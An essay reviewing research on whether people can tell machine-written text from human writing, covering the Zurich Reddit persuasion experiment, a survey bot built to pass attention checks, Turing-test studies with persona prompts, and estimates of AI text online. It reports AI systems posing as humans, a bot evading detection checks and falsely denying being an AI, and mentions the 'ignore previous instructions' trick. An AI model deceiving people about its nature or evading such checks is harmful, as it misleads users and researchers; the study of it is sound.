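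A machine could be extremely intelligent and still fail the Turing test because it had never had a childhood. French concluded that the test could detect only human intelligence. He compared it to a test of flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. They insist that a flying machine must look just like a seagull on radar, so an aeroplane would fail.

Kapor made a similar argument in his bet. A computer has no body, senses or feelings, so he thought a smart judge could expose it by asking about experiences every human has had. Kurzweil expected machines to learn about such things by reading. Kapor answered that people never write most of this knowledge down, and often couldn't put it into words.

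There is good reason to doubt both arguments' assumption that human life leaves too few traces in what people write. People often write about teddy bears and film stars, and a program that has read enough might learn which sounds suit each without ever having held a bear. A machine that passed French's test would refute his claim that passing takes a human life, but naming a bear is weak evidence of great intelligence. If the machine failed, the interrogator would learn only that it was not human. Questions like these are therefore a poor way to measure intelligence, even though they may be the best way to catch a machine.

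Kurzweil, by contrast, says that no set of tricks could get a machine without fully human intelligence through a properly designed test, because a competent judge can jump from any subject to any other. Whether he is right depends on how much of intelligence a judge can test through written language, which is a separate question from how often judges make mistakes.

### Taken to be intelligent

Rapaport accepts much of the case against the test, but he thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent. He thinks Turing's game describes how people make that judgment, and he compares the game to a televised cooking contest. A judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that the other judges love, and the winner is not necessarily the best chef.

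Turing made a similar point in 1948, in a passage that Rapaport quotes. He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends on their own "state of mind and training" as much as on the thing itself. One person might think a machine intelligent while another, who had found out the rules it followed, did not. Julia's players differed in much the same way, as Barry kept flirting with Julia while Lara recognized that it was a program.

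Rapaport thinks the gullibility Marcus complains about is a large part of what the test is about. This gullibility also has practical consequences. Rapaport once read in Google's automatic summary that David Alan Grier was an actor, a comedian and a professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he checked and found that there were two men with that name.

This is a good argument for paying attention to how people respond to machines. It doesn't show that passing the test measures intelligence, and Rapaport doesn't say that it does. He holds that language models satisfy "credulous" judges, who take fluent text at face value, but fail with "incredulous" experts, who look for abilities such as planning, memory and a concern for truth. He allowed that models might already have some of these abilities, and what he wrote about planning now looks out of date. But an expert who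 works from such a list is judging what the machine can do rather than whether it seems human, so a machine that openly admitted to being one could still satisfy that expert.

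## Can readers tell what wrote ordinary online text?

Most people do little better than guessing when they try to tell machine-written text from human writing, though a few do very well. Stories like those of MGonz and Julia could not show this, because nobody had counted how many people realized they were talking to a program. Researchers have since run much larger tests, some with readers who had not been warned about machine-written text and others with readers who knew to look for it.

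### Machine accounts on Reddit

The best-known test of unwarned readers took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that convince them. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted machine-written comments on the forum without telling anyone there.

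*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the program. One saw only the post it was answering. Another also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had inferred from their last 100 posts and comments. The researchers had trained the third on comments that had won deltas. The program wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a language model chose between them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply went up after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, to keep out anything harmful.

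The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, and 478 remained after the team discarded posts that were later deleted. The version given only the post received deltas for 17% of its comments, the personalised version for 18% and the specially trained version for 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary users. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%.

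According to the team, no user raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. As with Porr's blog, this silence is weak evidence that readers were fooled. A poster can award a delta to a good argument while suspecting that a machine wrote it. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum also has extensive rules meant to keep discussion civil. These may have discouraged accusations. Even so, the accounts argued with strangers for four months and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. If many readers had recognized the accounts as AI, somebody would probably have said so.

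The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators made it public, as none of the users had consented. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed that the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university stood by its ethics committee's approval but gave the lead researcher a warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The team abandoned the study.

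Students in *Sleeper Social Bots* (Doshi, Novacic and colleagues, 2024) also failed to identify bots, even though they knew they were in a study. They spent 20 minutes on a private social network discussing an invented ballot measure, typically with five bots and five members of the research team. The bots had 100-word life stories and instructions to spread five specific lies. This was a demonstration rather than a controlled experiment, and 20 minutes on one topic gave the bots few chances to make revealing mistakes.

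### A program that fills in surveys

Researchers who run paid online surveys have long used trick questions, called attention checks, to catch bots and inattentive respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program to get past them. The program adopted an age, income, education and home state, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks.

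The program also gave false answers about what it was. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. Westwood also tried tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, and the program declined 97.7% of them. It was least convincing on general knowledge, identifying 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood thought unrealistically high for a typical person. But it identified only 30% when playing someone who had not finished high school.

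These are impressive results against fixed checks, which cannot follow up on an odd answer. They don't show how a suspicious person would have judged the program, or that such programs are common in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where companies follow each account over time and check the device behind it. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. PNAS, the journal that published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

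Prolific also funded the best evidence on how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's researchers examined about 4,800 responses collected by 12 companies and found text that a machine had probably written in fewer than 1%. At a 13th company, Amazon Mechanical Turk, they found it in 16% of 400 responses. Those flagged answers were poor, while chatbots that the team ran on the same survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. The lead author, Andrew Gordon, therefore suspects that the answers came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models.

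Prolific's detector had correctly classified 125 surveys completed by chatbots and 124 completed by people. That is a good record, but the chatbots did not include Westwood's program, and Westwood notes that outsiders cannot check the detector because Prolific has not released it. A program designed to escape detection could be more common than these figures suggest. Most likely, machines can now pass for survey respondents, but on most platforms few people were yet using them to do it.

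### Readers who know to look

Most people still do badly when researchers warn them that a text may be machine-written and ask them to judge. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements about news text, and their ratings of human and machine writing overlapped almost completely. This was true for all six models tested, including small ones that anybody can download.

The results vary somewhat with the kind of text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) sums up earlier work in which people were right 50% to 52% of the time about self-descriptions and 47% of the time about poems. Training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognised machine-written text 59% of the time when its content was false but only 45% of the time when it was true. They may have treated dubious content as a sign of a machine, which would make truthful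 machine-written text harder to recognise.

Single posts might be too short to judge, so *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) used whole discussions. Two language models wrote imitations of real Reddit threads, matching their length and structure. The 203 participants saw a real thread and an imitation side by side and had to pick the human one. They were right 61% of the time.

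The team noted that 39% exceeds the familiar 30% pass mark, but participants still clearly did better than chance. They were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o but only 56% against Llama 3, an older model from Meta that may have learnt more from social media. The only persona instruction either model received was to behave like Reddit users.

Fifty-eight of the 203 participants got at least 80% right, and most of them mentioned the machine's tone or style when asked how they did it. Their scores are weak evidence that they were unusually skilled readers, because each person judged only about six pairs. If everyone had judged exactly six, with the same 61% chance of being right each time, about 50 people would have scored that high by luck.

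By late 2026 readers were doing no better with newer models. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), researchers had language models rework people's LinkedIn posts. Readers' ability to spot the altered posts was near chance. Telling the model not to sound like AI backfired, since readers flagged 45% of those posts as AI, compared with 39% of the posts that a model had simply refined. The researchers regard their detection rate as an upper limit because they had told readers to think about authorship, which people aren't prompted to do in a real feed.

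### The readers who can tell

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found people who are far better at telling what wrote a text in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid readers to judge 300 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and language models wrote the other half under the same titles. The readers had to explain each verdict in a paragraph.

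Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing. They correctly identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mislabeled about 52% of the human-written ones, so they did little better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The other five often used language models to write or edit, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

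The two groups looked for different things. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and correct grammar as a sign of a human. The frequent users knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", where a model would use a synonym.

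Familiarity is the best-supported explanation for the gap between this study and the others, because both groups read the same 60 articles in the first round. But only nine people took part, and the researchers chose the last four experts because their backgrounds resembled that of the first expert, who had done almost perfectly. All four also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

It also helped that the readers knew machines had written some of the articles, had a whole article to judge, and had to read closely enough to justify a verdict. Somebody scrolling past a two-line comment has none of these advantages. Length alone doesn't explain much of the difference, though. In the Reddit study, accuracy showed no clear trend with thread length. It was highest for threads of eight comments and fell back towards chance at sixteen, perhaps because people got tired.

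When a model writes an article from a title, its style runs through the whole piece, but a post it has only polished keeps the person's ideas and some of their wording, and readers have no original to compare it with. Even after a model had paraphrased the machine-written articles, the majority verdict on them was still correct every time.

Expertise can also go out of date. One of the five experts caught 87% to 100% of the machine articles in the first three rounds. Then the researchers switched to o1-pro, which OpenAI had just released. This reader, who relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing, caught 17% of the new model's articles, and none after the researchers had the model make its writing more human. The other four kept up, but the models were from 2024, and the same five people might not do as well today.

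### Imitating one particular person

A publicist or hijacker has to sound like a particular person, which is harder than sounding human. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, tested this kind of imitation with the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with two hidden players, someone the interrogator knows and another player pretending to be that person. The game is a live conversation, unlike the reading studies, but it is the closest anyone has come to testing the publicist and hijacker cases.

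The researchers first ran 30 rounds with only human players, in groups of three people who said they knew one another well. The interrogators picked the right friend 17 times, a score they could easily have got by guessing. Even when they were wrong, their confidence averaged 72%.

The team then built a program to imitate the lead author. It could draw on 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, the results of a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The interrogators were friends or colleagues who had known him for two to thirteen years. They chose the program over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, but chose the lead author himself over the program in 13 of 20.

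Neither result rules out guessing. Twenty coin tosses split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. The author was also at a disadvantage because he had to keep up two conversations at once. The program ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was well out of date by the time the study appeared.

Friends who identified the program said it exaggerated the real author's habits. It used too many emojis and repeated "Yo bruh", and it didn't object when someone called it incompetent. One interrogator recognised the real author because he mentioned a trip to New Orleans they had taken together. The program had been given the same exchange but did not use it.

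Players had to discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could be disqualified for asking unrelated personal questions, the kind a worried friend would ask in real life to check who was writing. A celebrity's followers usually can't ask such questions, and they have much less information to judge by. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a related study in which programs failed to fool a person's acquaintances but did far better with strangers. Publicists therefore have an audience that is easy to fool. Hijackers may too, and they often find an archive of the owner's messages in the account.

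### People mistaken for machines

Readers who are bad at spotting machine-written text also mistake human writing for it. If machines wrote 100 of every 1,000 articles, the inexperienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues would flag about 57 of the machine articles and about 470 of the 900 human ones, so nearly nine in ten of the articles they flagged would be human-written. Working alone, the average expert caught about 87% of machine articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of human ones. With the same mix of articles, more than a third of those the expert flagged would still be human-written.

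In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as machine-written. The author denies using AI. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite the case as a warning against treating a detector's score as proof. Readers reviewing books on Amazon also accuse authors of using AI, and nobody has established how often they are right.

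People who count bots also mistake humans for bots, and on a larger scale. Survey researchers once blamed bots for a surge of nonsensical answers. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how a researcher named Litman traced the answers to people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the payment. Some shared tips on how to get into surveys, and others bought and sold the identification numbers of approved workers.

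Other bot counts are accurate but don't measure how much text bots write. Fortune (2026) quotes a figure from the internet company Cloudflare that bots made 61.9% of requests to load pages on one day in August, but a bot can load pages without writing anything. Bots' share of accounts can also mislead. Doshi and colleagues cite a study of posts about Donald Trump's first impeachment in which bots were under 1% of users but produced over 30% of the posts.

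Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was meant for AI agents, with humans only watching. The agents' posts about their inner lives and plans attracted wide attention, but some people also posted while pretending to be agents. Readers expected machines, so these people could pass for machines with little effort. Readers who were fooled made the opposite mistake from Julia's admirers by taking a human for a machine.

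### Text with more than one author

Online text is often the work of both people and AI. In October 2026 OpenAI described two influence campaigns that it had shut out of ChatGPT, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and staffed it with local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents for the centre to "leak", and some of the resulting claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments attracted little notice.

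Both campaigns deceived people mainly about who was in control, as the Internet Research Agency did when it paid people to write its posts. A reader who correctly guessed that a machine had worded one of these documents would still not know who was behind it. The research centre's employees were sincere human beings, and anyone who met one would have been right to think so.

Most mixed authorship is less sinister. People ask a model to draft or polish something and then post it under their own name. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) applied a detector to 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and flagged about 9% as partly or wholly machine-written. Opinion pieces in three leading newspapers were 6.4 times as likely to be flagged as news articles in the same papers, and many of the flagged opinion pieces were signed by prominent public figures.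 Like 50 Cent's posts, these pieces may have been ghostwritten, but by a program. When the researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed using AI.

Some survey answers also mix human and AI writing. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34% of people on Prolific said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Rothschild and colleagues rightly distinguish this from a program taking the whole survey, because there is still a real respondent, who may agree with everything the AI wrote.

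### How much of the web machines write

The best current estimate is that about a third of new English-language web pages contain a substantial amount of text that a machine wrote or edited. This estimate is based on two studies that sampled the web differently.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) drew pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They took the longest paragraph of each page, dropped any shorter than 100 words, and ran the rest through a detector made by the company Pangram. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

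For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures the web roughly once a month. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The sample included many older pages. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

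The agreement between the two teams is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* explains that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and that these pages are not a random selection. Both teams also used Pangram's detectors, so they may share the same errors. The version Pew used flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and nearly all of those must have been false alarms.

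Visokay and colleagues tried to correct for such errors. They ran two detectors on 5.1 million Common Crawl pages and estimated how often each one missed machine text or flagged human text, partly by using pages from before 2022. They concluded that 24% of all pages in August 2026, counting old and new pages in every language, contained machine-written or machine-edited text, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

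That precision is hard to believe. For English-only pages their figure is 33%, while Pew found 10% a month earlier in the same archive with one of the same detectors. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and adjusted upwards for machine text the detectors miss, which may explain the difference. But when a correction can triple the estimate, uncertainty about the correction matters far more than sampling error. A safer estimate for the web as a whole is between a tenth and a third of English pages.

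These figures also count pages rather than reading time. Visokay and colleagues found machine text on 28% of pages from the web's least connected sites, such as those of small local businesses, but on only 12% of pages from the best-connected sites. The share was 6% on US government sites.

For social media the best figures come from Pangram itself. The company asked users of its browser extension to share what they saw, and collected about a million posts over two months, according to 404 Media. People who install a detector may not have typical feeds, and Pangram profits from concern about machine text. The Decoder reproduces its estimates of how many posts were fully machine-written between April and June 2026:

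| Platform | Posts of 50 to 250 words | Longer posts |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

People wrote 98% of replies on Reddit, so readers can still usually assume that a given reply there is human. That assumption would be wrong for about two in five long posts on LinkedIn.

### What platforms and laws use instead

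In July 2026 LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post because it "seems like AI slop". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the company had blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments in the preceding months. LinkedIn also dropped a tool that rewrote users' posts and strengthened its checks on who owns a profile. The button is the weakest of these measures because it depends on readers' judgment, and readers did little better than chance when judging altered LinkedIn posts. It may still catch writing that people find tedious, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

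Another approach is to require disclosure. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity, but only when the aim is to deceive them in order to sell something or influence a vote. The Zurich accounts did neither, so a law like this would probably not have applied to them.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. Companies that supply chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Companies that supply text generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as machine-written, with an exception for tools that only help with ordinary editing. Anyone who publishes machine-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start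 date for these duties, although in 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies more time to add the marks if their generators were already on the market.

The exceptions are sensible, but they cover much of what people now read. A columnist who has a model write an article and then checks it does not have to tell anyone. Anthropic's model Claude now adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to its text, according to Columbia Journalism Review, but Dolezal and colleagues call text watermarks easy to circumvent. They suggest platforms verify that text comes from a human instead of trying to detect machines.

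One way to do that is a proof of personhood, a credential showing that a real and unique human being holds an account, ideally without showing which one. The project World, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues such credentials to people who let a device scan their irises. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting scans. A person whose iris scan is stolen cannot replace it as they could a password. Checking passports instead would let somebody learn who is behind each account, which could endanger a dissident or a whistleblower writing under a false name. Cryptography can hide the link between the person and the account, but people then have to trust whoever issues the credential.

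Such a credential also can't show who wrote a given post, because its owner can paste in a model's words. Owners can sell or lend credentials too, as people already do with survey workers' identification numbers. The credential does limit how many accounts one person can run. The Zurich researchers could each have obtained one honestly and posted the same machine-written comments, but they could not have invented a new person for every account.

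## Can a warned questioner tell?

Until recently, interrogators in three-party tests usually identified the machine. Since 2025, several language models have passed as the human in about half their tests or more, mostly in short conversations with untrained interrogators.

The earlier tests gave mixed results. In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it was. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when their partner was a machine. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute two-party tests, interrogators judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human in 50% of games in 2023 and 54% in 2024, compared with about two-thirds for real people. *The Imitation Game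 According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) returned to the three-party game and removed the time limit. Its 37 interrogators in New Zealand questioned GPT-4-Turbo and a human for 14 minutes on average, and all but one identified the machine.

### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen's three-party test appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 paid participants through Prolific. Most people played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator sent the first message to each witness, chatted for up to five minutes, and then judged which witness was human and gave a reason.

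The machines were GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA. All the language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus some facts that the human players would know, such as recent news. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also played some of their games with a persona prompt. These were the win rates over 1,023 games:

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Both groups |
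|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were paying attention. If they had also picked ELIZA as the human half the time, a 50% win rate for a better program would not have shown that it could pass as human. Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA. Some of those who didn't had expected a machine to behave differently, including one who judged it human because "I don't think AI would be so rude".

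One interrogator was 87% confident that GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt was the human, explaining that it had "human vibes" while the actual human had "human imitation vibes".

The students did better than the Prolific participants, particularly against LLaMa, and the gap is unlikely to be due to luck. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could use what they had in common, such as slang and the lunch spots on campus. A win rate therefore depends on the interrogators as well as the machine. LLaMa won more than half the time against humans when the interrogators were strangers from across the United States, but slightly less than half the time when they were students on a single campus.

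The median game lasted only 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, which left little time to press a witness on an odd answer. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with 205 new Prolific participants and a 15-minute limit. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports win rates of 59% for GPT-5 and 56% for LLaMa, both with persona prompts, and 17% for ELIZA.

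The drop from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% can't be attributed to the ten extra minutes alone, because the model changed too. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they were in both experiments. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56% and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. The extra time probably helped interrogators a little, but not enough to pick out LLaMa. Different people took part in the two experiments, though, and the drops could be partly chance.

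### What interrogators asked

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games, asking about things like the witness's day or job. In 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included a question that tested knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined.

Interrogators were most often right when they said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, a common trick for getting a language model to break character. Few tried either, and the more popular questions worked less well. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least useful approaches. A likely reason is that models are trained on many accounts of ordinary days, so their answers on that subject differ least from a person's.

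But interrogators chose their own questions, so these figures don't prove that the questions made the difference. Someone who thinks of telling a witness to ignore its instructions may also be better at spotting machines in other ways.

People most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27% of reasons) or how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts were more accurate when they were based on how directly the witness handled questions, or on the witness not knowing something that any AI would know.

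Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made interrogators more accurate. This is surprising because frequent users did far better than others in the reading study by Russell and colleagues. Perhaps frequent users learn to recognise a chatbot's usual manner, which a persona prompt largely removes.

### The persona prompt

Without a persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa lost nearly two-thirds of their games. The researchers arguably deserve part of the credit for the wins, especially since they had tested five prompts and seven models beforehand and kept the best. Bergen, who partly agrees, told UC San Diego that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take" to do so.

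Jones and Bergen nevertheless call this "a distinction without a difference". They point out that programmers were responsible for everything ELIZA did, and that a developer could train a model to behave permanently as it does under the prompt. *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) has since shown that training can make models more humanlike. People who chatted with two programs side by side more often chose the specially trained one as the more human. But they were comparing two machines, so the result doesn't show that the trained model could beat a person.

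A Finnish study gives a better answer to Bergen's doubt. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) told ChatGPT 5.2 that they were organising a Turing test and asked it to write the prompt itself. With that prompt, interrogators did no better than chance. So by 2026, a model could itself write roughly the instructions it needed to appear human. The researchers added an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, and they acknowledge that this may have helped.

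Prompts can also reduce a model's chances of passing. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to reply in formal language, and it won one game out of 37. They attribute other researchers' more impressive results to the five-minute limit. But in their own data, the length of a game had no significant effect on whether the verdict was right, and in San Diego two models won more than half of their 15-minute games. Newer models and more casual prompts explain the better results more convincingly.

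The coaching doesn't matter to someone wondering whether a stranger in a chat could be a machine, because anyone who runs a bot can write a prompt. It matters much more when the win rate is used to measure how well the model understands people, since the people who wrote the prompt may have supplied some of that understanding.

### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction before they began that the machine would fail. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written language. Earlier imitation games between people had also suggested that Finns are hard to imitate, since even the Finnish-born children of Somali immigrants had difficulty passing as members of the majority.

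Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026. Each was an interrogator and a human witness at the same time, for different partners. The interrogator typed a question, saw the human's and the machine's answers together, and gave a provisional verdict before asking the next question. At the end, 17 interrogators were right, 16 were wrong, and 3 were too unsure to count either way.

Many interrogators had relied on a bad clue, colloquial Finnish, to identify the human. They cited it in 23 of the provisional verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. In an exchange that Segersven and Henttonen present as typical, an interrogator asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One said not to worry so much about what others think, and the other said to take up exercise sooner and buy Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator ignored the content and chose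 the first witness as the human because the answer lacked a comma and used a spoken word form.

In imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable clue because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. The interrogators didn't expect the model to get it right, but it did. Interrogators did better when they asked about personal memories and tastes, or about the known weaknesses of language models, but those who had asked about personal matters felt less sure of their final verdict. The overall score was close to 50% partly because good clues and misleading ones cancelled out, so an interrogator who knew not to rely on slang might have scored well above average.

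### Group chats, voices and pictures

In some other settings, people still do better than chance. Di Maio and colleagues put people and language models together in chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked everyone which of the others were human. The 17 human participants were 72% accurate, but that score is hard to interpret. The researchers state that a correct answer means naming all the humans in the room and nobody else, in which case guessing would succeed about one time in eight. But they also report that only half of the participants whom people named as human really were, which fits a more modest result. The models were small and freely downloadable. They wrote far more messages than people did, and their messages were more than three times as long, which must have made them easier to notice.

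Machines are easiest to detect when they have to speak. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, had 28 people record short conversations with nine voice systems, then asked 397 listeners whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the machine to be human in 7% to 31% of recordings, depending on the system. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

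The systems were nearly as coherent as humans, but their regular rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of "um"s and audible breaths gave them away. Like people judging a written text, the listeners couldn't ask questions, and a questioner would presumably have done at least as well. But Li and colleagues finished collecting verdicts by September 2025, and voice systems may have improved since.

In the largest study, too, people mostly judged responses without asking any questions. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes six tasks. Three involved language: captioning pictures, giving the first word that comes to mind, and conversation. The others were naming the main colour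 of a picture, listing the objects in it, and predicting where a person would look. Judges saw a response and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. Their average accuracy on each task was between 53% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Many of the 37 AI systems were several years old, so current ones might do better still. But the same researchers also ran a small live test in which interrogators questioned GPT-3.5 and a person side by side for up to 20 exchanges. The interrogators always identified which was which, even when the human witnesses tried to sound like machines.

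Some of the clues had little to do with conversation, so this result is weaker evidence of what questions can do than it seems. GPT-3.5 sometimes responded to an awkward question by saying that it was an AI. The human witnesses were typing on phones, so the speed and length of their replies differed from the machine's. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a Llama model whose safeguards they had disabled, interrogators began to make mistakes. They made fewer as the conversations got longer, up to the limit of eight exchanges.

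### Machines as interrogators

Programs can now often tell who is human better than people can, at least from a transcript. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave various programs both conversations from each of 557 games in the San Diego experiments. The original interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. GPT-5.5 was right in 76% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, was right in 89%.

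The two language models did well only in the easier games, where the witness had no persona prompt. Claude was right in 96% of those games, but in only 59% of the games where the witness had one. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 58%, and the human interrogators' from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly fell, because a persona prompt changes a model's manner without removing all the statistical patterns in its text. But GPTZero was right in only 59% of the games against ELIZA, which isn't a language model and produces different patterns, while both language models identified ELIZA every time.

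These judges had an advantage over the human interrogators, because all of them were newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on those models' output. They may do less well against witnesses as new as they are. Still, if an interrogator in 2025 could have pasted both witnesses' replies into a detector this good, they would have had little trouble telling GPT-4.5 from the human.

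A language model may also detect the right cues but reach the wrong verdict. Hasan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to pick the human in the same 557 pairs, and it was right 65% of the time. They then had it rate each conversation separately for 32 traits, and fitted a simple formula to turn the ratings into a verdict. The formula was right 77% of the time, even though it used only one conversation at a time.

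Other AI judges have done badly. The small models in the Turing Hotel were 47% accurate and too ready to call other participants human. Li and colleagues found nine general-purpose models unreliable at judging speech, but their purpose-built system did well. In October 2026, Agarwal reported in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* that seven chatbots had identified three AI participants across 98 tests. Chatbots that assume nearly everyone is human would produce a similar figure, so it is weak evidence of how humanlike the hidden participants were.

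### When nobody finds a difference

If interrogators do no better than chance, that doesn't prove the machine talks just like a person. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, give two possible explanations for such a result. The machine's replies may contain no trace of their origin, so that nobody could do better than guess, or they may contain traces that the interrogators miss or misread.

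Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time. They must have misread some of the evidence, since someone who always chose the witness they rejected would have been right 73% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues tested the two explanations with written answers rather than live conversations. People and GPT models explained why a character in a short story had lied, joked or misunderstood something. Human judges saw one human answer and one GPT answer and had to say which was which. A simple statistical model, using features such as typing errors, length and punctuation, could separate human answers from GPT-4's 98% of the time and from GPT-5's 92.5%, so plenty of traces remained in the newer model's text.

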